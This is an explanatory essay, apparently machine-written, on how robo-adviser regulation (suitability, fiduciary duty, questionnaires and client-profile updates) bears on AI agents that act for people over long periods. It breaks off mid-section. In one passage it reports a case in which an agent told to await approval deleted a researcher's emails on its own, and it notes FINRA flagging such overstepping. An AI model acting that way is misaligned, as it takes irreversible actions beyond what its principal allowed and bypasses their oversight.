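# Lessons from robo-adviser regulation for AI agents that act for a person over decades

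## How robo-advisers work and why they are compared with AI agents

A robo-adviser is a regulated firm or service that gives investment advice or manages portfolios mainly by algorithm. The first commercial ones, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012. Human advisers had mostly sold diversified portfolios and routine upkeep to richer clients, and robo-advisers offered both at a low price to people with small savings. The client usually lets the firm trade in the account without asking before each transaction, a power called discretionary authority.

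Someone who opens a robo-adviser account at 30 may still have it at 80 and may check it only occasionally. This is long-horizon delegation, in which a person gives authority to act that lasts years or decades and rarely checks how it is used. Legislators wrote the rules for it with human advisers in mind (the main US statute dates from 1940), and robo-advisers had to operate under those rules.

AI agents now raise the same problem outside investing. An AI agent here means a system built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as buying, booking or moving money, rather than only answering questions. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) treat robo-advisers as one of four predecessors of such agents, along with ad blockers, recommender systems and spam filters. Firms and volunteers introduced all four to act for the user, and all four have been in use long enough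 for scholars to see the results. Robo-advising is unusual among them because duties toward the client were in force long before the technology arrived. It is therefore a fairly good case for studying what happens when firms automate a job that already carries obligations.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

Gamba and colleagues describe a process that is much the same everywhere. The client fills in a questionnaire about finances, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance (willingness to take risk). An algorithm assigns the client to a risk category. Each category has a model portfolio, which is a ready-made mix of asset classes. The firm builds this mix from exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares or bonds and trade like a single share. Software then invests the client's deposits and keeps the portfolio close to the model mix.

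Robo-advisers choose investments using modern portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz set out in 1952. In this theory, some mix of assets has the highest expected return for any given level of risk. Once the firm has settled how much risk a client wants, only a small set of mixes is worth considering, so a few answers on a form can largely determine how the client's money is invested.

Denise, an invented client, is 30 and single, rents her flat, earns $62,000 a year and wants to retire at 65. She opens an account with $10,000 and sets up a deposit of $300 a month. She ticks "nothing" when asked what she would do if the market fell by a fifth. The algorithm puts her in a category called "growth", which allocates 80% of her money to stock funds and 20% to bond funds. Her answers become her client profile, the record of facts, goals and risk attitudes on which the firm bases its advice.

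Suppose stocks then rise by 25% while bonds stay flat. Her $8,000 in stocks becomes $10,000, her bonds are still worth $2,000, and stocks now make up 83% of the account. The software rebalances by selling $400 of stock funds and buying $400 of bond funds, which returns the account to its 80/20 target. Without rebalancing, a long rise in stocks would leave her with a riskier portfolio than the one she agreed to.

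Some US platforms add tax-loss harvesting. Say Denise paid $5,000 for a stock fund that is now worth $4,000. The software sells it, records a $1,000 loss for tax purposes and immediately buys a similar fund so that she stays invested. (US tax law disallows the loss if the two funds are "substantially identical".) She can set the loss against gains elsewhere, which saves her $150 this year at a 15% tax rate. Much of the benefit comes from delaying tax, however. If she sells the new fund years later for $6,000, she will owe tax on a gain of $2,000, instead of the $1,000 she would have gained by keeping the original fund. Software can do this cheaply for every small batch of shares, which would be tedious by hand.

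Rebalancing returns Denise's portfolio to the mix that matched her answers at 30. If those answers go out of date, good rebalancing keeps her in the wrong mix more reliably than leaving the portfolio alone would.

And they do go out of date. Here is the rest of her life, with the traces that each event leaves in the account.

| Age | What happens to Denise | What the account records |
|---|---|---|
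| 34 | She marries a man with a pension and some debts | Nothing |
| 36 and 39 | She has two children | Deposits fall to $150 a month |
| 45 | She loses her job and looks for work for eleven months | Deposits stop; she makes two withdrawals |
| 52 | She divorces | Half the balance leaves |
| 66 | She retires | Monthly withdrawals begin |
| 78 onward | She begins to decline mentally | Repeated password resets, an odd transfer |

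A firm that watched only the account would miss the wedding and could easily misread the other events, since deposits also fall when someone buys a boat. The events also call for different responses. At 45, Denise may feel the same about risk as she did at 30, but her risk capacity, which is how much loss she can bear without missing essential goals, has shrunk because she may have to sell in a bad market to pay the rent. At 78, she may no longer be able to judge the instructions she gives.

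### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the person who delegates work the principal and the one who does it the agent. In finance, the principal is the client. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent usually knows more than the principal, has its own interests, and does work that the principal cannot easily check.

Human financial advisers often serve their clients poorly. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, describe bank managers who recommend high-commission deposits to clients they do not suit, brokers who trade too often to meet sales targets, and insurance agents who gloss over exclusions. They also report a Canadian finding that can be explained without greed. Among advised households, the adviser's own characteristics, such as taste in investments, accounted for more of the variation in portfolios than the client's risk tolerance, age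 or time horizon did. Clients with different lives ended up with similar portfolios. They paid about 2.5% a year, some 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds charged, or an extra $1,500 a year on savings of $100,000.

Robo-advisers looked like a remedy for conflicts of interest because many charge a percentage of the assets they manage instead of a commission on each sale, and they apply one set of rules to every client. Feng and colleagues argue that the conflicts partly moved elsewhere, for instance into portfolios that favor the firm's own funds.

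AI researchers study a related problem called alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what its principal wants rather than a substitute that was easier to specify or measure. Software with no interests of its own can still fail at this if someone gave it the wrong objective, or gave it the right one when Denise was 30 and never revisited it. A robo-adviser combines both problems, since a firm with commercial interests runs an algorithm whose objective comes from a form. In the textbook versions of both problems, the principal's wishes are given and the task is to make the agent serve them, but that assumption fails for Denise by her mid-thirties.

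### The duties, and who bears them

Suitability is the requirement that advice fit the client's situation, goals and ability to bear loss. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, applied it to robo-advisers in guidance of February 2017, reprinted in the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). An adviser must reasonably determine that its advice is suitable, and the staff asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires supported their ongoing advice as well as the initial recommendation. The older cases the staff cited involved more obvious failures, such as one from 1989 in which an adviser with discretionary authority had put clients who wanted low risk into uncovered options, contracts whose losses can exceed the money invested.

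The know-your-customer duty here means the duty to learn and keep current the facts needed to advise a client. (Banks use the same phrase for identity checks against money laundering.) European law sets out in some detail how firms must ask about risk tolerance and capacity, document the answers and turn them into recommendations. Gamba and colleagues trace the short, structured questionnaire partly to such rules, because it leaves a file that a supervisor can audit. But an SEC bulletin for investors, also in the Morgan Lewis collection, warned that in many cases the client would have to keep the file current.

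Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to serve another's interests. US investment advisers owe it to their clients under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and it has two parts. The duty of care requires an adviser to inform itself, give advice in the client's best interest and monitor as the relationship requires. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's, and requires it to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Brokers have a narrower obligation to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend something, and a customer who picks her own trades gets much less protection.

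In the United States, the SEC supervises the larger investment advisers and the states supervise most of the smaller ones. Massachusetts issued two policy statements on robo-advisers in 2016. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body, oversees brokers. In the European Union, the main law is a directive called MiFID II. National authorities enforce it, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issues guidelines to keep them consistent. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) writes and enforces detailed rules.

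In all these places, the adviser that bears the duty is a firm, and the software is a tool it uses. For example, in a 2011 case cited in the SEC staff's footnotes, the SEC found that two affiliated advisers in the AXA Rosenberg group had breached their fiduciary obligations by concealing a material error in their quantitative investment model and delaying the fix.

A robo-adviser's client can name the firm that owes her a duty, but a person using an AI agent has no such firm by default. Despite its name, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that software has no assets with which to pay a judgment. They also doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on the developer, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions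 directly. They therefore want legislators or regulators to impose one.

### AI agents that act for people in late 2026

An AI agent receives a goal and carries out the steps using tools, stored information and often payment details, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. Genasci Smith and colleagues place current products on a spectrum, from those that pause for approval before each action to those that complete a whole task unsupervised.

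OpenAI announced its personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. Dots keep working after the user closes the chat. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. In November OpenAI gave dots a way to pay, called ChatGPT Wallet. It requires a security check for every purchase and is for now available only to US subscribers to the Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make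 purchases*, reports that OpenAI aims to give agents more control eventually.

The US broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or to run a standing "Loop" that looks for opportunities overnight. The agent trades from a dedicated account. The customer can cap the size of its trades and choose whether to confirm each one beforehand. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced all of these transactions, each account averaged around 200 a day, too many for a customer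 to approve by hand.

Other firms let outside assistants act on customers' accounts. The crypto exchange Coinbase has let ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from these accounts since June, within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Scalable Capital in Germany followed in August, and its customers can also use the assistants to set up savings plans, according to Hong's *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (2026). Wealthsimple in Canada has been more careful. Its own assistant, Penny, prepares transfers and trades, but only the user can press send, according to a company director quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026). Scalable and Wealthsimple both started as robo-advisers, so their own histories connect the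 two technologies.

It is unsettled whether the old duties apply to these products. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on a friend's. Several brokers take a similar position in their terms. Public, for example, leaves the customer to determine whether a strategy is suitable, the comparison site Finder found. But the SEC and FINRA have both stressed that a registered firm's obligations do not depend on the technology it uses, as Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) notes. A firm can accept that principle and still deny that it is advising anyone. Robinhood's analogy seems right for the order to buy Ford stock, where the customer has made the choice, but much weaker for the overnight Loop, where the agent decides what counts as an opportunity. Democratic members of the House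 Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its view, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. FINRA names this as a risk in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of a human employee. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted them instead.

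None of these products has served anyone for even two years, so most users have hardly had time to change. Approval at every step also hides the problem of outdated instructions, because the principal can refuse each request. If Denise, out of work at 45, had to confirm every purchase, she would decline the ones she could no longer afford. Robinhood already lets agents act without confirmation, and OpenAI expects to do the same. An agent working that way would keep acting on what Denise wanted when she last gave it instructions. Robo-advisers have worked under that condition for well over a decade, with regulatory oversight, which makes them a useful comparison when asking what a delegate must do when its principal changes.

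## How a questionnaire becomes an investment objective

Before a robo-adviser can manage Denise's money for decades, the firm must work out from her questionnaire what it is trying to achieve for her. Suitability law determines how much the firm must find out about her and how closely the portfolio must match her answers.

### Suitability and best interest

To meet the suitability standard in the SEC staff's 2017 guidance, an adviser must reasonably determine that its advice fits the client's financial situation and investment objectives. Because the standard applies to the determination, an adviser that asked sensible questions and drew a sensible conclusion has met it even if the portfolio then loses money. In practice, the standard mostly excludes bad matches between clients and investments. The enforcement cases in the staff's footnotes, which Morgan Lewis reprints, include a 1993 action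 against an adviser who recommended a risky pool of mortgages to retirees and others of limited means.

Many portfolios can be suitable for the same person, and a duty to act in her best interest narrows the choice among them. Suppose two funds track the same index, one for 0.05% a year and the other for 0.75%. They hold the same shares, so if one suits Denise, so does the other. An adviser who puts $50,000 of her money into the more expensive fund because its sponsor pays him has arguably given suitable advice, but she pays an extra $350 a year and gets no benefit from it. For a US investment adviser, suitability is only one part of the fiduciary duty.

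The Investment Advisers Act does not list the facts an adviser must collect. In 1994 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required a reasonable inquiry into each client's finances, investment experience and objectives. It never adopted the rule, though its staff later took the view that the proposal only described advisers' existing duties. The depth of the inquiry would have depended on the service. A comprehensive financial plan might require the client's income, debts, marital status and insurance policies, and a narrower service might need less. FINRA's suitability rule for brokers was stricter. It listed the relevant facts, and a broker could skip one only after documenting why it did not matter for that customer.

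### From answers to a share in stocks

The main thing a robo-adviser takes from the form is how much of the money to put in stocks. A standard model from portfolio theory shows how much depends on reading the client correctly. Call the share in stocks w, and suppose that the rest sits in a safe asset. The client likes return and dislikes variance (volatility squared), and a number called gamma, her risk aversion, states how strongly she dislikes it. She wants the w that makes this as large as possible:

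w × (expected excess return) − ½ × gamma × w² × variance

The excess return is what stocks earn above the safe asset. The first term grows in proportion to w and the second with its square, so beyond some point more stocks add more risk than they are worth to her. Setting the derivative to zero gives that point:

w = (expected excess return) / (gamma × variance)

Assume an excess return of 5% a year and a volatility of 18%, which makes the variance 0.0324.

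| Gamma | Share in stocks | Loss on $100,000 if stocks fall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | $30,900 |
| 3 | 51% | $20,600 |
| 4 | 39% | $15,400 |
| 8 | 19% | $7,700 |

If the firm assigns a client a gamma of 2 when her true gamma is 4, it doubles the risk she takes. The firm never asks for gamma directly, and hardly anyone could state their own. When Denise ticked "nothing" at 30 and the algorithm put her in 80% stocks, the firm in effect assigned her a gamma of about 1.9.

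In this model, holding twice the right share of stocks hurts a client more than holding half of it. A client with a gamma of 4 who holds the right share gains as much from owning stocks as from an extra, risk-free 1% a year. If the firm gives her twice that share, she is no better off, by her own standards, than if she owned no stocks. If it gives her half, she keeps three-quarters of the gain. A firm that cannot tell whether a client's gamma is 2 or 4 therefore has a reason to lean toward caution, apart from any fear of lawsuits.

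The portfolio also depends on inputs other than the client's answers, such as the excess return the firm expects from stocks. If the firm expects 3% instead of 5%, a client with a gamma of 2 gets 46% in stocks rather than 77%. Two firms could assign Denise the same gamma and still give her very different portfolios, and she would have no easy way to find out why.

Gamma represents risk tolerance, but the formula has no term for risk capacity, so a firm has to add it as a limit. Suppose Denise, at 45, is out of work and has $40,000 in the account, $32,000 of which she will need for rent and food over the next year. She can afford to lose $8,000. If stocks can halve in a bad year, she should hold no more than $16,000 of them, or 40% of the account, however calm she feels about losses. A civil servant with a secure salary might give the same answer about a falling market but have no such limit.

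The opposite combination is also fairly common. A rich retiree may be able to afford a large loss but be so upset by it that he sells at the bottom. Using the lower of the two measures is a sensible starting point, but it can leave a nervous 30-year-old with too little to retire on. She needs to hear about that trade-off before she accepts it.

### What regulators wanted from the form

By 2017, SEC staff had reviewed several robo-advisers' questionnaires and found that they varied a good deal. Some firms based recommendations on age, income and financial goals, while others also asked about time horizon, risk tolerance or living expenses. Some forms gave clients no room to explain their answers, and a firm might have nobody to ask follow-up questions.

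The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions were clear to clients and gathered enough information to support the advice. A pop-up box with an example might help someone who does not know what "investment horizon" means. They also wanted firms to deal with inconsistent answers, either by alerting the client on the spot or by flagging the file for review. Their examples included a client who asks for a conservative strategy but wants to invest mainly in high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with weak credit, and an elderly client who reports a long time horizon. The firm has to ask the second client about her answer, because it may be accurate if she is investing for her grandchildren. Software that changed an accurate answer would make the advice worse.

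Many firms also let clients override the recommendation, for example by moving a slider toward more risk. The staff suggested that a firm explain why another portfolio might fit the client's stated goal better, and that it consider alerting her when her choice doesn't match her profile. She can still take the riskier portfolio, but she knows that it departs from the advice.

This was all staff guidance, phrased as things a firm "may wish to consider", and the Commission neither approved nor disapproved it. A firm with a poor questionnaire was at risk only if the questionnaire led it to breach the underlying duty.

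FINRA had covered similar ground for brokers in March 2016, when it wanted firms to assess both risk capacity and risk willingness and to address contradictory answers. Its list of effective practices, as JD Supra summarized it, also included checking whether the customer should be investing at all, rather than saving or paying off debt. Suppose Denise's new husband owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22%. Paying it off saves the couple $1,100 a year with certainty, whereas $5,000 in a portfolio that returns 7% would earn $350 in an average year. Choosing a different mix of funds would not make up the difference. Yet in Financial Planning's *FINRA Vows Keen Oversight of Digital Advice Tools*, an industry commentator, Bruckenstein, said that, to his knowledge, most robo-advisers that dealt directly with clients did not make this check. A firm that charges a percentage of the assets it manages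 earns nothing from someone it advises to repay a card instead of investing.

### Can a form be enough?

In an April 2016 policy statement, Massachusetts regulators said that fully automated robo-advisers, as firms then structured them, "may be inherently unable" to meet the fiduciary obligations of a state-registered adviser. The firms relied on a brief questionnaire and took the answers as true. They did not typically ask about assets held elsewhere. They could not tell whether the person answering was a child or had failing mental capacity, and they left it to clients to notice if the service did not suit them.

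The regulators also objected to the contracts. One popular firm's agreement made the client responsible for determining that the investments served her financial needs. Many agreements required the client to indemnify the firm for losses in the account, which was unusual with human advisers. The regulators said that written disclaimers could not make up for a state-supervised firm's failure to do the core of its job. But they acknowledged in a footnote that nothing in the law prevented an online adviser from complying, and that human contact did not guarantee compliance.

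A second statement, in July, covered human advisers who passed clients' money to an outside robo-adviser. These advisers had to name the robo-adviser, explain what they added for their own fee, and tell clients if they could get the robo-adviser's service directly.

In a reply published that October, the law firm Morgan Lewis argued that the critics were wrong to assume a single standard of care for every advisory relationship, because the standard depends on the services the client has agreed to buy. Human advisers limit their services too. Some write a financial plan but take no responsibility for updating it, and some manage one part of a client's wealth and ignore the rest. The firm also said the critics had no data to support their assumption that human advisers routinely provide the full service. It cited a report in which only 8% of advisers would accept clients with less than $100,000,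 and argued that many small savers would get no advice at all if they couldn't get limited advice.

I̶n̶ general the reply is right about scope.

A saver who wants help with one goal does not need a full financial plan. The reply is weaker on outside assets, because these can make even narrow advice wrong. A client might have $50,000 at a robo-adviser, 60% of it in stocks, and another $150,000 in her employer's shares. The firm sees a moderate allocation, but 90% of her money is in stocks, most of it in the company that pays her salary. One more question would have revealed this. Calling the scope negotiated is also a stretch, because the firm drafted it and the client clicked "agree".

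The SEC staff took a position between the two in guidance the following year. They accepted limited services but warned firms not to imply that they offered a comprehensive plan, or considered a client's other accounts, if they did not. The Massachusetts position had little reach because it did not apply to SEC-registered advisers, which included most of the popular robo-advisers. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Policy Statements* still listed both documents in early 2026.

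### What audits of the questionnaires found

Tertilt and Scholz (2018) tested how robo-advisers used clients' answers. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) reports that they studied seven German, three British and three American firms between April and June 2016. They sorted the questions into 35 subcategories under general information, risk tolerance and risk capacity, and examined how combinations of answers related to the recommended portfolios. On average, the firms asked fewer questions about risk than human advisers did, and some of the questions had no effect on the risk assessment. Such questions waste the client's time and may also mislead her, since anyone who has typed in her monthly expenses will assume that they affect the assessment.

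Most of the questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether questions meant to capture the same trait produce answers that move together. For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r, the standardized version is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between questions is 0.3, four questions give an alpha of 0.63 and ten give 0.81. Researchers often look for at least 0.7, so a firm that shortens its form to keep impatient customers makes it less reliable. But a low alpha is not always a fault, because risk tolerance and risk capacity are different things, and a form that covers both should produce answers that do not move together. The dead questions are probably a more damaging finding than a low alpha.

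In *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, Boreiko and Massarotti (2020) invented three clients and submitted each to 53 robo-advisers, 25 in the United States and 28 in Germany, which produced 159 recommendations. All three clients were 48-year-old men who worked in logistics, earned about $64,000 and were saving for retirement. They differed mainly in their attitude to risk, although the conservative one also had dependents and the aggressive one was single.

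| Invented client | Average share in stocks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |

The averages fall in the right order, and Boreiko and Massarotti conclude that the firms do recognize different risk profiles. But the conservative man could be advised to hold no stocks or only stocks, depending on which website he used. Differences between the three profiles accounted for only 28% of the variation in the recommended share of stocks. Adding the firm's country, the number of portfolios it offered and the mix of funds on its menu raised the figure to 58%.

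A firm's menu of funds mattered most for the most conservative client. When the share of stock funds on the menu was ten percentage points higher, the share of stocks in the portfolio recommended to him was about eight points higher, compared with about one and a half points for the other two men. Boreiko and Massarotti attribute this to firms favoring the assets they know best. Firms that target risk-tolerant investors may also offer more stock funds, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, the conservative client ends up with too much risk.

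Part of the spread may come from the invented clients. Each was 48, saving for retirement and gave an investment horizon of three to five years, which is odd because someone on a middling salary is unlikely to retire by 53. The SEC staff wanted firms to flag this kind of inconsistency. A firm that gave more weight to the retirement goal would recommend more stocks than one that gave more weight to the horizon, and either choice would be defensible. A human adviser would presumably have asked when the client planned to stop working.

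In the Canadian data mentioned earlier, Foerster and co-authors (2017) found that client characteristics explained only about 12% of the variation in the share of stocks among clients of human advisers. This figure is not comparable with the 28% for robo-advisers, because Boreiko and Massarotti designed their clients to differ sharply in risk attitude, whereas real clients differ less and have more complicated circumstances. Both studies do suggest that much of what a client receives depends on which adviser she uses, whether human or robo-adviser.

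None of these audits shows whether the answers were accurate. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* by changing only the order of the options. They asked more than 3,000 experienced American investors how large a one-year loss they could tolerate on $100,000. When the largest loss, $40,000, came last in the list, 28% chose it, compared with 39% when it came first. The order did not affect answers to factual questions, such as the respondent's age.

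They then ran a randomized trial with 7,141 clients of a large Chinese robo-adviser. The firm adds up points from 11 questions and places each client in one of five risk categories. When the answers to each question were listed with the lowest-scoring one first, 48% of clients scored in the riskiest category. When the order was reversed for the other half of the clients, 57% did.

The effect also appeared in what clients bought. Among the 1,746 clients who bought the firm's robo-advised products during the trial, those with the reversed form put about 3,280 yuan more into its aggressive strategy. The average purchase was 27,840 yuan. This estimate is only just distinguishable from chance. The reversed form also made clients about 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any robo-advised product, so the two groups of buyers may not have been quite alike. Yan and colleagues suspect that some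 people saw a strategy too risky for them and decided not to buy. They expect a stronger effect in the United States, where robo-advisers usually trade without asking the client again, which gives the client less opportunity to notice a problem.

### When a delegate can safely know less

The European Union is moving toward asking clients fewer questions about some products. Its Retail Investment Strategy, a package of changes to MiFID II and related laws, would drop the test of a client's knowledge and experience for simple, low-cost products. The law firm Linklaters reported in mid-2026 that the Council, which represents the member governments, had endorsed the package but Parliament had not yet done so. Linklaters expected most of the changes to apply from around the second quarter of 2029.

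There is a decent case for this. A knowledge test protects people from products they do not understand, and a broad index fund is unlikely to surprise a novice. The test can also do harm if a firm steers a beginner away from stocks because she has never owned any. But a client's knowledge of investing is separate from how much she can afford to lose, and a cheap fund held in the wrong proportion can still double her risk.

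The allocation formula gives a rough estimate of how much a firm needs to know about a client's attitude to risk. If a firm asked nothing about risk and put everyone in 50% stocks, then under the assumptions used above, a client with a gamma of 2 would keep 88% of the gain from a perfectly fitted portfolio, and a client with a gamma of 4 would keep 91%. For people in that range, a better questionnaire would add little. But a client with a gamma of 10, who should hold about 15% in stocks, would be better off in cash than in the 50% portfolio. So would Denise at 45, if a crash meant that she could not pay the rent. A firm can therefore offer one moderate portfolio and know little about its typical client, provided that it reliably identifies the people for whom the portfolio is wrong.

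Low fees matter for a similar reason. For a client with a gamma of 4, the whole gain from stocks is worth just under 1% a year, so a 1% fee would cancel it even if the fit were perfect.

How much a delegate needs to know also depends on how easily the client can undo a mistake. She can sell an index fund within a day, perhaps at a loss, but an insurance contract with heavy exit charges would hold her to a decision based on little information. A delegate can work with less information when it can choose only among moderate, cheap options that are easy to leave, but it needs more than a handful of answers once it can concentrate her money or lock it up.

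### Agents that infer goals from few signals

An AI agent often starts with less information than a robo-adviser. The one-sentence instruction behind a Robinhood Loop may contain no time horizon and nothing about rent. The agent still has to act on some level of risk, so it will supply one from its training or default settings.

Unlike a fixed form, a language model can ask follow-up questions. It could ask the 48-year-old when he means to retire, or ask Denise whether she has debts. This would fix several of the defects that the SEC staff listed. However, a conversation contains many more accidental cues than a form. If reversing a list can move one client in twelve into another category, the examples a model happens to offer, or the option it mentions first, could plausibly do the same. Yan and colleagues could detect the bias because thousands of people saw one of two forms that were identical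 except for the order of the list. When every client has a different conversation, nobody can make that comparison afterward. An agent could test itself by asking an important question twice, in different forms and some days apart, and treating the answer as uncertain if the replies differ.

Agents can also infer goals from behavior, as recommender systems have done for years. Gamba and colleagues describe how YouTube, around 2011 and 2012, stopped optimizing mainly for clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails, and turned to watch time. Behavioral data is plentiful and shows what people do rather than what they say, but researchers still disagree about whether watch time reflects what viewers value or merely what holds their attention. An agent that learns Denise's taste in hotels from ten years of bookings has the same problem. It has another when she loses her job, because the bookings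 date from when she had a salary.

An agent, too, can consider which error would do more harm. If it is unsure whether Denise wants to spend $1,000 or $2,000 on a holiday, it should plan around the lower figure and ask before exceeding it, since she can easily add a night but may be unable to get a refund. Sometimes, though, acting is more cautious than waiting. An agent that puts off renewing her health insurance because it is unsure which plan she prefers could do her far more harm than one that picks a tolerable plan.

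An agent's principal needs to see the objective it has inferred, stated in terms she can judge. Denise learns very little from the word "growth", but she can reject "If stocks fall 40%, you would lose about $31,000 of your $100,000." The agent would learn more from her objection than from another item on a risk scale. Outsiders can also check the inference by using Boreiko and Massarotti's method of giving the same invented person to many agents and comparing what each one does with her money.

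## Keeping the client profile current

A firm that assessed Denise correctly at 30 still has to find out when her situation changes. It can ask her again on fixed dates or after an event in her life, or it can only invite her to get in touch. An updating trigger is an event or date that obliges the adviser to ask again about the client's situation. An invitation is weaker because it relies on the client to notice the change.

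If a firm asks clients for updates every January and a client loses her job in February, her profile is wrong for eleven months. Updating the profile when such an event happens is faster, but only if the firm hears of the event. Inviting clients to report changes takes little effort, but they can easily ignore the invitation.

### What a stale profile costs

The allocation formula used for the questionnaire also gives a price for being wrong. Take the value to the client of holding the right share of stocks, subtract the value of the share she actually holds, and the result simplifies to

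loss per year = ½ × gamma × variance × (held share − right share)²

Suppose a client's gamma was 2 when she filled in the form, so the firm put 77% of her money in stocks. Her gamma then rises to 4, which makes 39% the right share, but nobody asks her again. With the same variance as before (0.0324), the loss is ½ × 4 × 0.0324 × 0.386², or about 0.96% a year, which is $960 on $100,000. The money does not leave her account, and on average she will earn more than she would with fewer stocks. But the extra risk cancels her whole benefit from owning stocks, and moving to 39% would be worth $960 a year to her.

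Since the formula squares the gap, small changes in gamma make little difference. If her gamma had risen only to 2.5, the right share would be 62% and the loss about 0.10% a year, a tenth as much. The loss also depends on the direction of the change. A client whose gamma falls from 4 to 2 while she still holds 39% in stocks loses 0.48% a year, half the loss from the opposite change. A firm with limited attention should therefore look for big changes, especially those that leave a client with too much risk.

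The formula covers only risk tolerance. When Denise loses her job at 45, her gamma may not change, but her risk capacity shrinks. If the firm leaves her $40,000 account at 80% in stocks and stocks then lose half their value, her money for the year's rent and food runs out three months early.

### Dates, events and invitations in the rules

The most exact timetable in US law for keeping a client's profile current is in Rule 3a-4, which the SEC adopted in 1997 for a different purpose. A program that manages thousands of small accounts in nearly the same way looks rather like a mutual fund, which has to register as an investment company. Under the rule's safe harbor, a program that meets certain conditions does not count as an investment company. *Status of investment advisory programs*, in eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lists the conditions. When the client opens the account,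 the firm running the program must ask about her financial situation and objectives. At least once a year it must contact her to find out whether these have changed. At least once a quarter it must tell her in writing to get in touch if they have, and give her a way to do so. Staff who know the account must also be reasonably available to her.

Some firms objected that the yearly contact and the quarterly notice duplicated each other. The SEC explained the difference in *Status of Investment Advisory Programs under the Investment Company Act of 1940*, the release that adopted the rule. The firm only has to send the notice, and can include it with the quarterly account statement. For the yearly contact, the firm must actively try to get information from the client, although a letter or email with a questionnaire is enough.

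The safe harbor is "nonexclusive", so firms don't have to meet its conditions. A program that skips the yearly contact may still not be an investment company, depending on the facts. But few firms would want to defend that position afterwards, so the rule gives robo-advisers with discretionary authority a good reason to contact clients every year.

The fiduciary duty itself sets no timetable for updating a client's profile. In *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which covers robo-advisers too, the SEC says that an adviser with an ongoing relationship will "generally" need to update an ordinary client's profile. How often depends on the circumstances, including whether the adviser knows of events that could have made the profile inaccurate or incomplete. In the SEC's example, an adviser who wrote a financial plan and still gives advice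 may have to update the profile after a relevant change in tax law, or on learning that the client has retired, married or divorced.

In the 2018 draft, the SEC wrote that an adviser "must" update the client's profile. It dropped the word from the final version because it thought any such obligation depends on what is reasonable. This probably changed little, since a "must" with no set date would have required the same judgment.

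The reference to what the adviser is aware of matters more. Tax law is public, but the firm learns of Denise's wedding only if somebody tells it. A robo-adviser that asks few questions and sees only the account will seldom learn of such events, so it will seldom have to update her profile because of one. It must still maintain a reasonable understanding of her objectives, so ignorance protects it only to a point. But a regulator would have to show that the ignorance was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the firm missed a deadline.

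Brokers have to update client records less often, and the task is lighter. Under the record-keeping rule published on eCFR, a broker sends each customer a copy of her account record within 30 days of opening the account and then at least every 36 months. A prominent note asks her to correct any mistakes and report future changes. If her investment objectives change, the broker has to send an updated copy within 30 days. The rule applies only to accounts for which the broker has had to judge suitability in the past 36 months. FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* gives the record's main purpose as helping regulators check compliance with the suitability rules, which may explain why the record contains so little. The required items include employment, income, net worth and objectives, but not a spouse or children. If Denise had held a brokerage account, she could have married, had two children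 and still returned an accurate record each time. Even so, the SEC noted when it adopted the rule that brokerage firms had particularly opposed periodic updates.

In Canada, a firm must review a client's information at least every 12 months if it manages the account with discretion, and at least every 36 months for most other accounts. In the European Union, ESMA's suitability guidelines let the firm choose the interval but call for written procedures that cover which information to update, how often, and what to do if the client does not supply it. ESMA gives reaching retirement age as an example of an event that might prompt an update. ESMA also wants firms to guard against inducing a client to "update" her profile when her circumstances have not changed, which makes the profile worse so that a product the firm wants to sell appears suitable.

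### How often should a firm ask?

A rough calculation shows what the interval ought to depend on. It is an illustration, with assumptions chosen to keep the algebra short.

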